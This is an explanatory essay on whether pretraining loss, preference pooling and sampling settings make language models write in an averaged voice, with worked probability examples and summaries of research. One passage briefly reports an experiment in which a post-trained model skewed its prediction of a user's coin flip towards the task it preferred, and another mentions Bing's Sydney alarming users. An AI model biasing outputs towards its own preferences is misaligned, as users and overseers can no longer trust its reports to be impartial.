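# Whether Pretraining Loss and Preference Averaging Erase Individual Perspective from Language Models

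## The claim and the training it is about

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers build one in two phases. During pretraining, the program learns to predict an enormous collection of human writing, from encyclopaedia articles to forum arguments. During post-training, developers turn it into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, partly by rewarding the kinds of answers that raters prefer. A handful of these assistants now write for hundreds of millions of people, and people often complain that they all write in the same smooth, agreeable, slightly empty way.

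The averaging claim is that a program trained on everybody's text, and then on the pooled preferences of many raters, has to end up near the statistical middle, with the individual writer averaged out. The survival claim is that individual style or conviction persists through the same training, or even results from it. Supporters of the two claims often talk past each other because they have different stages of training in mind and mean different things by "individual".

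### What the critics claim

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) gave an early and popular version of the claim in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*. A JPEG file saves space by discarding some of a picture's detail, and the software fills in each missing pixel with the average of the pixels nearby. Chiang thought ChatGPT did much the same with words. For example, when ChatGPT is asked to describe losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence, he wrote, it takes two points in "lexical space" and generates the text that would lie between them. He called this a "blur" tool for paragraphs.

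Eighteen months later, Chiang (2024) shifted his argument from compression to choice in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*. He estimates that a ten-thousand-word story embodies about ten thousand choices and that a hundred-word prompt supplies about a hundred of them, so the program has to fill in the rest. It can average the choices that other writers have made, which Chiang equates with "the least interesting choices possible", or it can imitate one particular writer, which he thinks yields derivative work. The second option is a significant concession, because if a program can imitate a particular writer, then training has not merged that writer into an average, even if the imitation is derivative.

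Chiang's deeper objection is that a language model has no intention to communicate, so nobody is speaking when it prints "I am happy to see you". No measurement of prose style could settle whether he is right. In a later interview that TU Dresden published, he called generative AI "a dilution of intention".

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) give the fullest academic statement of the claim in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, an opinion paper in the journal Trends in Cognitive Sciences. They argue that the training text overrepresents dominant languages and ideologies, and that training amplifies this skew because it favours patterns that are frequent and easy to generalise. The result, they argue, is a system that "privileges central tendencies" at the expense of rare expressions and minority voices. The centre they describe leans towards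 the norms of "Western, liberal, high-income, highly educated males", so if it is an average, it reflects the people who wrote most of the text rather than people in general.

The paper's preprint, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), which has the same title, described the narrowing more strongly as "inherent in the modeling objective itself", since next-token prediction "favors high-probability continuations". The journal version replaces that sentence with the milder one about amplification. The change matters because better data might help if training only amplifies a skew already in the data, whereas no improvement in the training text or in post-training will undo the narrowing if the objective itself causes it.

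Much of the evidence in the journal paper does not separate the effects of the two phases of training. For instance, Sourati and colleagues report that researchers gave GPT-3.5 the World Values Survey and a moral questionnaire a thousand times, with settings meant to bring out variety, and its answers varied substantially less than people's do. The finding is valid for GPT-3.5, but that model had been through both phases, so the result does not show which phase reduced the variety.

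Chiang tested his analogy with a prediction. Resaving a JPEG degrades it each time, so he predicted that OpenAI would keep model-written text out of GPT-4's training data. He added that the analogy would no longer hold once models produced output as good as their input. But Sourati and colleagues note in the preprint that academic groups and companies have since then increasingly used models to write training data for newer models. They take this as a reason to expect more narrowing, while by Chiang's test it would be a sign of quality. Neither conclusion is safe, since developers do this partly because human annotation is expensive.

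Nathan Lambert, who trains language models for a living, puts nearly all the blame on post-training. In Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, a newsletter essay from late 2025, he lists these causes:

- Developers balance many goals in preference training, such as helpfulness, clarity and honesty, and style is both a minor goal and a hard one to measure.
- Providers optimise for "the average user", and users disagree about what good writing is, so quirks lose out.
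- Good prose takes longer to read. Most users want to get through an answer quickly, and the people who create the training data often earn a fixed sum per item, which gives them a reason to move on.
- Training picks up easier signals, such as flattery and sheer length.
- Developers train models to stay neutral on sensitive topics, while the best writing, in Lambert's view, states an opinion without apology.

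Only one item on Lambert's list, the one about the average user, is strictly an argument about averaging. A single hurried rater would produce most of the other effects, and the neutrality is company policy. The list is therefore much better evidence that model prose is bland than that averaging preferences makes it bland.

He also thinks that developers apply the chatty house style "almost entirely" during post-training. Base models, which have only been pretrained, have not been pushed toward that style, though Lambert finds them too unreliable to be great writers. His own team, while preparing a release of its Olmo model, came to prefer versions that scored lower on popular chatbot rankings. The critic Sam Kriss recalls something similar as a reader. In an excerpt from his article in Longreads' *Why Does A.I. Write Like That?* (2025), he credits GPT with a "strange, brilliant, impressively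 deadpan sense of humor". These are impressions, but they are hard to reconcile with the preprint's wording, because if prediction alone flattened prose, base models ought to be the dullest of all. A short note called *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?* sides with the survival view, concluding that people look at a chatbot its makers have deliberately made boring and mistake what they see for a limit of language models in general.

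The journalist Max Read suggests an economic explanation in *Will A.I. writing ever be good?*, an issue of his newsletter Read Max. He finds the next-token explanation satisfying and possibly true. "But we don't actually know that it's right," he writes, because nobody has really tried to make a model that is great at writing. He argues that developing an idiosyncratic voice costs money, for a person or a program, and that there is rarely enough demand to pay for it. Read compares chatbot prose to the glib blurbs that magazines used to run before their feature pages, which overworked editors wrote on deadline and readers found easy to read. He borrows Lambert's example of GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model with slightly better prose, which the company withdrew almost at once because it was slow and expensive to run.

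"Never really tried" is a little too strong. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in 2025 that the company had trained a model "good at creative writing" and posted a short story as proof. An earlier issue of Read Max covered the announcement. Kriss, whom Read quotes at length, counted seven uses of "quiet", "hum", "humming", "echo", "liminal" and "ghosts" in the story's roughly 1,100 words. One story that a company picked for publicity is weak evidence either way. Read is therefore still right that the blandness of products nobody built to write well is little evidence of what the training method allows. But his argument gives no reason to think that a serious attempt would succeed.

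### One prompt, from raw text to reply

Given the prompt "Describe the sea in one sentence.", the program first cuts it into tokens, which are usually common words, punctuation marks and fragments of rarer words. Each word in this prompt would probably be one token, and the full stop another. A word like "plateful" might split into "plate" and "ful".

In next-token prediction, the model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has tens of thousands of entries or more. A separate step then picks one token and appends it, and the model computes new probabilities for the next position. Repeating these steps produces longer text, such as a whole essay.

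Pretraining makes the model's probabilities accurate. Developers feed human text to the model and, at every position, compare its probabilities with the token that the author wrote. The penalty, called the cross-entropy loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. It is 0.69 if the model gave the token a probability of 50 percent, and 4.6 if the model gave it 1 percent. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the penalty slightly smaller. Nobody grades the prose at this stage, so the loss is calculated the same way for tired sentences and brilliant ones.

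A base model continues documents, so its response to the prompt "Describe the sea in one sentence." may look odd. The model may continue with "Describe the forest in one sentence." because, on the web, the prompt could easily be a line from a school worksheet. It may also continue with a pupil's answer or a teacher's complaint about pupils' answers, since the prompt leaves the kind of document unclear.

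In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts paired with good answers and continue training the model on this much smaller collection, with the same sort of penalty. The model then rarely continues the prompt as a worksheet. It answers with a sentence about the sea, in roughly the register of whoever wrote the example answers.

In preference training, which follows pretraining, the model generates two answers to the same prompt, such as "The sea stretched out, vast and shimmering, beneath an endless sky" and "The sea was the colour of dishwater and looked bored". Seven in ten raters might choose the first. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second model, the reward model, to many thousands of such judgements, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains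 the language model directly on the pairs of answers. Both methods shift probability towards sentences like the first and away from sentences like the second. How much of the minority's taste the model keeps depends on how the method combines the raters' judgements.

The last step, sampling, happens each time somebody uses the model and changes nothing inside it. Imagine that the reply has got as far as "The sea was" and that only five tokens could follow. The temperature setting reshapes their probabilities: the software raises each one to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales them to add up to one. Low temperatures exaggerate the favourite and high ones even things out. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps only the likeliest tokens, as few as it takes for their probabilities to reach a total of p, and discards the rest. With invented figures, rounded:

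| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-p of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| calm | 40% | 56% | 30% | 47% |
| blue | 30% | 32% | 26% | 35% |
| grey | 15% | 8% | 18% | 18% |
| loud | 10% | 4% | 15% | 0% |
| bored | 5% | 1% | 11% | 0% |

As the temperature approaches zero, "calm" wins every time, a setting that engineers call greedy decoding. So sampling can strip out the unusual word all by itself, even where the model has learned perfectly well how often people use it. (A commenter under Read's post made the converse point: consumer chatbots run at temperatures above zero, so they do not simply print the likeliest word each time.)

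Raising the temperature is a weaker remedy than it sounds, because post-training may already have changed the probabilities it adjusts. Suppose preference training has pushed "calm" to 97 percent, with the other four tokens sharing the rest. At a temperature of 2, "calm" still has a probability of around 75 percent, compared with 30 percent in the table. Researchers call this concentration on a few answers mode collapse. The reference page *Generative AI mode collapse* calls temperature useless after such training, with the same distribution at every setting. That is somewhat overstated, since the higher temperature does change the distribution in this example, but the page is right that temperature has less effect after such training. The symptoms it lists include steering unrhymed verse towards rhyme and being unable to produce random numbers.

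### Mean, mode and mixture

An "average voice" can mean three very different outcomes. Suppose 55 percent of writers call the sea gentle and 45 percent call it murderous. A model that produced the mean would call the sea moderately rough, which none of them wrote. A model that produced the mode, the most common answer, would call it gentle every time. A model that produced the mixture would call it gentle in about 55 percent of its replies and murderous in the rest.

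A language model can give "gentle" and "murderous" separate probabilities, so it doesn't need a token halfway between them, and its vocabulary contains none. Pixels are different, because brightnesses of 100 and 200 can be blended into 150. Each new token also depends on the tokens before it, so a reply that starts by calling the sea murderous will tend to continue in the same tone. A hundred replies from a mixture could read like a hundred different people. The cross-entropy penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, which suggests that pretraining, at least, produces a mixture rather than a blend.

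The popular statements differ on which statistic they describe. Chiang's missing pixel is a mean, while the "high-probability continuations" in the preprint by Sourati and colleagues are modes, or close to it. *Semantic ablation* (2026), an article in The Register, attributes dull AI prose to greedy decoding and RLHF, and describes the model as drifting to "the center of the Gaussian distribution". In a Gaussian, or bell curve, the mean and the mode are the same point, which may be why they are so easy to confuse. Nothing suggests that the ways of describing the sea form a single peak. Greedy decoding is also a setting that somebody chooses when running the model, not something training imposes.

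Even Chiang's sock example is a doubtful case of averaging, because the average of all the text on the web would sound nothing like the eighteenth-century prose of the reply he quotes. That reply opens with "When in the Course of human events" and keeps the same style while discussing laundry. It combines a subject from one place with a diction from another because a user asked for that.

### Range, distinctness and commitment

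"Individual perspective" also has more than one possible meaning. It can mean range, the ability to produce many different individual voices and views when the context calls for them. It can mean distinctness, which is how far a model's default voice is from other models' voices and from typical human text. Or it can mean commitment, where a model holds one position across rewordings, topics and pressure from the user.

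A model can have any of these without the others. A perfect mimic, for example, would have superb range but no commitment. Given the opening of a socialist's newspaper column, it would finish the column as the socialist would, and it would do the same equally well for a libertarian's. If someone asked it whether rents should be controlled, with no column attached, its answer would depend on which sort of author the phrasing suggested. A good base model ought to behave roughly like this.

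The chatbot in Read's long quotation from Kriss is nearly the reverse. It put a "soft hum of distant conversation" in a story about a party and used the word "quiet" ten times in 759 words in an essay about pebbles. That voice is easy to recognise and hard to get rid of, so its range looks poor. Its distinctness is high on one half of the definition, because few people write like that. Whether it meets the other half is unclear, because if every company's model has the same habits, the voice belongs to chatbots as a class rather than to any particular one.

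A model's lack of range can also be mistaken for success. Sourati and colleagues cite a model that was asked to give thoughts on immigration as a person with impaired vision. It began by apologising for being unable to observe the border visually. The model changed its voice as asked, but the result was an outsider's caricature. A test that measured only how much the replies differed would have scored it as variety.

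People's hopes differ most over commitment. Lambert wants models that state their views loudly, and his candidate for the best writer relative to its intelligence is Sydney, the early Bing chatbot that Microsoft quickly reined in after it alarmed users. Sydney had a voice, but Lambert doesn't test whether it would have given the same opinion to forty users who each put the question differently. Giving the same answer every time would not by itself refute the averaging claim, since a chatbot could meet every rewording of the rent question with "there are good arguments on both sides." Better evidence against the claim would be a model that holds a position away from the middle and keeps to it when someone pushes back.

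The survival claim implies something different for each phase of training. If pretraining preserves a mixture of authors, a base model should show a wide range of views and little commitment to any of them. A settled character would then have to come from post-training, which might narrow that range. A finding of narrow range together with a strong, peculiar default voice would count slightly against both sides.

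| | Averaging claim | Survival claim |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Narrow from pretraining onwards; imitations slide back towards the common style even under explicit instructions | Wide in base models; losses begin in post-training, and a different prompt or different training can reverse them |
| Distinctness | Low: default voices sit close to typical human text and close to one another | High: default voices differ recognisably from typical human text and from one another |
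| Commitment | Hedged, middling or majority answers, with nothing firmer behind them when a user pushes | Little in base models; after suitable post-training, one position that lasts through rewording and pressure, including positions away from the middle |

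## Theory: what next-token training converges on

Pretraining adjusts a model's probabilities to lower the cross-entropy loss. To find out how this affects individual voices, one can work out which probabilities minimize that loss. These probabilities, which take a few lines of algebra to derive, do not represent an average voice, although they involve averaging in a narrow sense.

### The probabilities with the lowest loss

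In the earlier example, 55 percent of writers call the sea "gentle" and 45 percent call it "murderous". Write p(x) for the share of writers who choose token x, and q(x) for the probability that the model gives it. Token x costs the model −log q(x) and turns up with frequency p(x), so the expected loss is

L(q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

The proof that this is smallest when q equals p rests on one fact about logarithms: log r is never greater than r − 1, and equals it only when r is 1. Put q(x)/p(x) in place of r, multiply by p(x), and add up over all the tokens that writers use:

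Σ p(x) log [q(x)/p(x)] ≤ Σ [q(x) − p(x)] ≤ 0

The second sum cannot exceed zero, because the p's add up to one and the q's to at most one. Splitting the logarithm and rearranging gives

−Σ p(x) log q(x) ≥ −Σ p(x) log p(x)

The left side is the model's loss. The right side is the loss of a model whose probabilities equal the writers' real frequencies, and any other probabilities give a higher loss. This minimum, the entropy of p, measures how unpredictable the writers are, so training cannot remove it.

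In the sea example, a model that gives "gentle" 55 percent and "murderous" 45 percent, matching how often writers use them, has an expected loss of 0.69. Giving "gentle" 90 percent raises the loss to 1.09, and giving it 99 percent raises it to 2.08. A model that was certain of "gentle" would incur an infinite loss the first time somebody wrote "murderous". The expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match writers' usage, which is hard to reconcile with the suggestion in the preprint by Sourati and colleagues that next-token prediction by its nature favours high-probability continuations.

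*What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) contrasts this task, which it calls distribution estimation, with response prediction, where a system returns one answer and aims to be right. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. Somebody who always guesses heads will be right 60 percent of the time, while somebody who guesses heads on 60 percent of the tosses and tails on the rest will be right only 52 percent of the time. Training purely for accuracy should therefore push a model to give the mode, the most likely answer. Pretraining does not score guesses this way, but a model can still learn to give the mode if its training text consists of people's predictions. Sensible people all predict heads for this coin, so a model that matches their writing perfectly will predict heads every time.

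The mean is the best answer to a different problem, in which a program must output a single number and pays the square of its error. Suppose a missing pixel has a brightness of 100 half the time and 200 half the time. If the program outputs a, its expected penalty is

½(100 − a)² + ½(200 − a)²

The derivative is 2a − 300, which is zero at a = 150. The penalty there is 2,500, against 5,000 for either of the real values, so the program does best with a shade that never occurs. This is the blur in Chiang's JPEG analogy. It comes more from requiring a single number than from squaring the error. If a language model were penalized by the squared error of its probabilities instead of a logarithm, it would still do best by matching the true frequencies, since p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² is smallest at q = p.

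### Two letter-writers

The frequencies in the derivation are those for a given context, and context is what lets individual authors back in. Imagine a training text that consists of letters by Ruth and Charlie, who wrote half each. Ruth closes nine letters in ten with "regards" and the tenth with "cheers". Charlie does the reverse. With nothing else to go on, the best probability for "regards" is

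½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5

With no context, the averaging claim is right in a narrow sense, because the optimum is an average of the writers' distributions, weighted by how much each of them wrote. The resulting even split matches neither Ruth's habit nor Charlie's. But the average is over probabilities, so each generated letter still closes with one word or the other.

Now suppose the letter contains the phrase "I trust you are well", which Ruth uses in 8 letters out of 10 and Charlie in 2 out of 10. Of every ten letters with the phrase, eight are Ruth's, so the best probability for "regards" becomes

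0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A second, independent clue of the same strength makes the odds 16 to 1 that Ruth is writing and raises the probability of "regards" to about 85 percent. More clues bring that probability closer to 90 percent but not above it, because Ruth writes "cheers" in one letter out of ten.

Using the clues also lowers the loss. The expected loss on the closing word is 0.69 for a model that ignores the phrase, 0.57 for one that uses it, and 0.33 for one that could always tell who was writing. Pretraining therefore pushes a model to tell authors apart wherever that helps predict the next word, though only tests on real writers' texts can show how well it succeeds.

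A clue can also come from the model's own output. A model that has learned these letters perfectly and writes one from scratch will use Ruth's phrase about half the time. Letters with the phrase will close with "regards" 74 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for letters without it. Each letter starts from an average of the two writers and drifts towards one of them as it goes on.

A low sampling temperature exaggerates whatever lead the favourite already has:

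| What the letter reveals | "Regards" at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.5 | Always the likeliest word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | A tie |
| One clue for Ruth | 74% | 89% | 100% |
| Two clues for Ruth | 85% | 97% | 100% |
| Ruth is certainly the writer | 90% | 99% | 100% |

In the training text, 26 percent of the letters with one clue close with "cheers". A model that always picks the most likely word never closes these letters that way. Even when Ruth is fully identified as the writer, sampling at a low temperature produces an imitation more rigid than her own writing.

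### A predictor of many authors

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tried the same idea on an imaginary encyclopaedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe a different set, and a third believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and lists ten propositions. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles, without author labels, and then had it write new ones.

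Of the network's articles, 31 percent fitted the first kind of author, 33 percent fitted the second, and the remaining 36 percent fitted only authors who believe everything. The training text contained equal shares of the three. A simple classifier that read the network's internal state partway through an article could identify the kind of author 98 percent of the time. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first kind of author, it wrote propositions from their set 89 percent of the time.

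Andreas argues that the network as a whole has no beliefs, since one article contradicts the next. In the terms used earlier, it has range without commitment. The experiment was easy, though, because it had only three kinds of author and more than 3,000 articles by each. There are far more real authors, and most have written far less.

His evidence from real text concerns broad types of speaker. He recounts an experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit learned to track whether a review was favourable, and it predicted simplified ratings with 92 percent accuracy. Setting the unit's value high or low made the network write favourable or hostile reviews. If the network had averaged the reviewers' opinions, it would have had no such unit and all its reviews would have been lukewarm.

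Andreas also discusses TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen so that the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a standard prompt, about 38 percent of a model's answers were truthful. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58 percent, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20 percent, although neither contained any facts about the questions. The unpopular correct answers had survived pretraining, and a description of the speaker was enough to bring many of them out. (The professor was still wrong 42 percent of the time.)

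None of this shows that a model can maintain a particular person's outlook. Andreas gives an example of a GPT-3 model's passage in which the narrator never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, but also had a mother who always made it for her when she was a child. The passage is grammatical, but no single author with a coherent memory would have written it. Andreas interprets such lapses as failures to infer an author or to keep writing as the same one. Models have improved a great deal since 2022, but a model can avoid these contradictions and still miss most of what distinguishes one writer from another.

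### One character out of many

If a base model predicts text by many authors, it is not obvious why a chatbot built from it should have a recognisable manner. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*, published on a blog of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, real and fictional, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes in a dialogue with a user. They credit the basic idea to Andreas and several others.

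In the formal version of the persona selection model, each post-training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, and it shifts probability toward the hypotheses that best predicted it. In the letters example, if post-training consists of a single letter that closes with "regards", the probability that the Assistant is Ruth rises from 50 to 90 percent. This raises the probability of "I trust you are well" from 50 to 74 percent, even though that phrase wasn't in the training letter. Something similar seems to happen in real models. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a model to use archaic bird names led it to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, including a claim that the United States has 38 states.

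On this account, post-training can give a model a narrow default voice without removing its ability to write in others. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, the model wrote the rest of a computer file in which the request might have appeared, much as a base model would. They also cite Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the base versions of those models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. If so, the Assistant resembles characters already in the training text.

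Formally, post-training produces a distribution over versions of the Assistant rather than a single character, and the conversation so far can shift that distribution further. The account therefore gives more reason to expect a recognisable default voice than stable opinions. It also doesn't specify which character post-training will favour. That could be an eccentric or the blandest professional in the training text, whom readers might well describe as an average.

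Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and one of their own experiments counts against its strictest version, in which post-training only reweights characters. They wrote prompts in which a user promises to flip a coin and do one task for heads and another for tails, then had the model finish the user's message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer one of the two kinds of task and avoid the other. In one such prompt, the model gave the outcome tied to the preferred task 88 percent of the time and the other outcome 1 percent. Across many versions of the prompt, its base model typically stayed near 50 percent. The user's coin flip should not depend on the Assistant's preferences, so post-training had changed more than the Assistant character.

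The account is also hard to refute. Marks and colleagues suggest that when a chatbot contradicts itself about whether 3 + 5 is 8, the model is simulating a coherent character badly. They may be right, but the same explanation could fit almost any incoherent behaviour.

### Where real models fall short of the optimum

The derivation assumes a model that can represent any distribution in any context. Real models have limited capacity, so they have to treat many different contexts alike. If a model cannot pick up the phrase that separates Ruth from Charlie, the best it can do is give "regards" a probability of 50 percent in both their letters. Limited capacity therefore causes averaging over whichever authors the model fails to tell apart. The resulting imitations are too varied, with "cheers" appearing too often in Ruth's letters and too seldom in Charlie's. The model loses the difference between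 the two authors but still uses both words, so this is a different problem from always choosing the same word.

Andreas gives reasons to expect some of this blurring. Nobody labels the training text with its authors' beliefs and goals, and systems that infer hidden causes from unlabelled data often settle on the wrong ones. He adds that a person's full set of beliefs and goals would not fit into the few thousand tokens of context that models could handle in 2022. Models can now handle longer contexts, but this helps only when somebody supplies the extra text.

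Rare authors are harder to identify. Suppose Ruth wrote only one letter in a thousand and everybody else writes like Charlie. After one clue of the same strength as before, the probability that Ruth is the writer is still only 0.4 percent, and it takes five such independent clues to raise it to about 50 percent. This caution is justified, because a phrase that other people use in 2 letters out of 10 is weak evidence for somebody so rare. The greater worry is that the model may have seen too few of Ruth's letters to learn her habits.

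Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, analyse the related problem of how often a model will produce something that appeared exactly once in its training data. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, with the frequency of the i-th most common word proportional to 1/i^α. With m words of training text, the share of these one-off items is proportional to m^(1/α − 1). For computer code, where they measured α at about 1.5, a thousand times more data would cut the share tenfold. For ordinary prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and extra data hardly reduces the share, because new rare words keep appearing.

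The theory is about tokens. Cao and colleagues suppose that ideas follow a similar pattern, but they do not extend it to authors. If it does apply to authors, there will always be many writers whom a model has barely seen, however much text its developers collect. Sourati and colleagues' complaint about minority voices is therefore better supported here than their complaint about the objective. The loss does not push rare writers towards the centre, but a model that has not learned their habits can draw on little except the habits of other writers.

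Some prompts contain almost no clues about the writer. "Describe the sea in one sentence." could have come from nearly anyone, so the best prediction is an average over everyone who might have written the reply, weighted by how much they wrote. If Ruth had written nine-tenths of the letters, a letter with no clues would close with "regards" 82 percent of the time, and a user who asked for only one letter would probably not see "cheers". This fits Chiang's point that a short prompt leaves most of a story's choices open. A base model makes those choices by drawing on the population of writers, although each choice narrows the next.

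The population that a model learns to match is also one of texts, which can differ from the population of people or of facts. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of a yellow one. Opinions may be skewed in the same way, since some people who hold a view rarely write about it. A model can therefore match its training text perfectly and still misrepresent the public. The obvious remedy is to change the training text.

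### Errors that build up in long texts

When generating text, a model continues its own output instead of human text, and one slightly odd token makes the next more likely to be odd. Cao and colleagues measured the size of this effect by comparing the model's log loss, which is its average cross-entropy loss on human text, with its entropy, which is the same average on text the model generated. A model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal. Output tends to be incoherent when the entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low.

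They tested base models from four families, with about half a billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model wrote a long continuation of the opening of a Wikipedia passage, a story from a Reddit writing forum or a solution to a programming problem. As the document went on, the loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly, while the entropy on the models' own text kept rising.

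Larger models were hardly any better at this. For the two kinds of prose, the gap between entropy and log loss shrank roughly as model size to the power of −0.05, so a model ten times larger has a gap only about 11 percent smaller. The exponent was around zero in the older model families and around −0.13 in the newer ones, where a tenfold increase in size shrinks the gap by about 26 percent. For code it was around −0.3, which halves the gap for the same increase. These figures are fairly close to what the theory of one-off items predicts, though Cao and colleagues want to see more datasets before relying on the match. They also speculate that the newer families do better because their developers added a late stage of pretraining on cleaner and less diverse text. If so, part of the improvement came with a loss of range.

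The averaging claim would lead one to expect the reverse of what these base models did. As their texts grew longer, they became more erratic instead of settling into a safe middle voice. (They might still keep returning to the same few answers when asked an open question, which this experiment did not test.)

People do not want to read erratic text, so they sample at a lower temperature or cut off unlikely tokens with a method such as top-p. Cao and colleagues confirmed that lowering the temperature reduces entropy but raises log loss on human text. They use log loss to measure variety because a model can keep it low only by giving a reasonable probability to everything that people write. In Ruth and Charlie's letters, with one clue present, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the entropy of the closing word from 0.57 to 0.35 and raises the loss on real letters from 0.57 to 0.66.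 A top-p setting of 0.7 would remove "cheers" entirely, because "regards" already has 74 percent of the probability.

Truncation reduces variety because it removes unlikely tokens regardless of why they are unlikely. These tokens include both the errors that derail a long text and the unusual word choices by which readers recognise a particular writer, and a cut-off based on probability alone cannot separate the two. Larger models have the same problem. The temperature that matched entropy to log loss was similar for small and large models, which may be why people still truncate the large ones about as heavily.

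Cao and colleagues prove that a model could in principle become calibrated without any increase in log loss, if a procedure could predict how unpredictable the rest of a text will be after each candidate token. The sampler could then avoid rare words that lead to nonsense and keep those that lead to sensible text. Their version needs a separate predictor for every position in the text and every token in the vocabulary, so they describe it as impractical.

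Instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, involved the same trade-off. The tuned models had lower entropy and higher log loss than their base models, and the largest tuned models had too little entropy, so their own writing was more predictable to them than human writing was. Cao and colleagues compared finished models that developers had tuned in different ways, and they call for more controlled experiments to explain why the size of the effect varies.

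## Theory: what training on pooled preferences converges on

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so its optimum is also a mixture, but of the people who wrote the example answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models can miss this optimum by being too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset. Preference training has a different optimum because it rewards answers that score well, regardless of what proportion of writers would have written them.

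That optimum depends on how the judgements of many raters are combined into a single score for each answer, and on β, the strength of the KL penalty for changing the model. The scores determine which answer training favours most, and a larger β leaves more probability on the other answers.

### From votes to scores

Seven raters in ten preferred the shimmering sea to the bored one in the earlier example. To turn such votes into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each answer a score u and assumes that a rater will choose answer a over answer b with probability

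P(a over b) = exp(u(a)) / [exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))]

Only the gap between the scores matters. An even split implies a gap of zero, and a split of 70 to 30 implies a gap of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Developers fit the reward model with the same logarithmic penalty as in pretraining, but apply it to predicting which of the two answers the rater picked. With only two answers, the fitted scores reproduce the split exactly. The three raters in ten who liked the bored sea still affect the scores, because the gap would be larger without them.

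With three or more answers, one score per answer generally cannot reproduce every split. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses what the scores preserve when judgements depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that influences a judgement but that the reward model never receives, such as who the rater was. Its main theorem assumes unlimited votes on randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Under those conditions, the scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate earns one point from each voter for every rival they rank below it.

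The reasoning behind the theorem is short. At the lowest loss, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is zero. Leaving aside a small penalty that keeps the scores finite, this requires

Σ P(a over b) = Σ (share of raters who prefer a to b)

where both sums run over all the rival answers b. The left side is the number of wins that the scores predict for a, and the right side is the number it really has. An answer with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so it must have more real ones too.

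Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an answer's Borda count equals its average percentile in the raters' rankings. Pooling therefore averages the positions that raters give to answers, not the answers' text.

A ranking doesn't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose developer asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80 percent of users come from richer families and find the information slightly annoying, they outvote the rest, and the chatbot learns to leave it out. Yet the remaining users may need the grant to afford college at all. The researchers prove that no algorithm can reliably fix this from votes alone, because the same votes are compatible with very different strengths of feeling.

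The loss would matter less if disagreement between raters were only noise. When people's deviations from the average are random and independent across answers, the scores rank answers by their average benefit. Taste in prose probably doesn't meet that condition, because a reader who dislikes lyrical writing will dislike it repeatedly.

### A compromise that nobody likes best

Suppose raters compare four sentences:

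- A: "The sea stretched out, vast and shimmering, beneath an endless sky."
- B: "The sea was the colour of dishwater and looked bored."
- C: "The sea was calm and grey that morning."
- D: "The sea is a large body of salt water."

Half the raters like lyrical prose and rank the sentences A, C, D, B. The other half like dry humour and rank them B, C, D, A. Each sentence earns these points:

| Sentence | From a lyrical rater | From a dry rater | Average |
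|---|---|---|---|
| A (shimmering) | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| B (dishwater) | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| C (calm and grey) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D (salt water) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these votes gives C the highest score, 0.53, although nobody ranks it first. A and B score 0, and D scores −0.53. These scores imply that 63 percent of raters prefer C to A, but the raters are actually evenly split.

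C can keep its lead even when one group is clearly larger. If a share s of the raters are lyrical, A earns 3s points on average and C always earns 2, so A overtakes C only when s exceeds two thirds. With 60 percent lyrical raters, A would beat each of the other sentences in a direct vote, but the reward model would still score C higher, with 2 points against 1.8.

This is the closest the theory of pooled preferences comes to the averaging claim, since the sentence with the highest reward is one that nobody loves and nobody hates. But the result depends on which sentences are compared. Without D, the other three tie at one point each when the groups are equal, so C wins only because everybody ranks D, a duller sentence, below it. In preference training, the model itself usually writes the sentences, so a compromise can win only if the model has written one, and its lead depends on what else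 the model has written.

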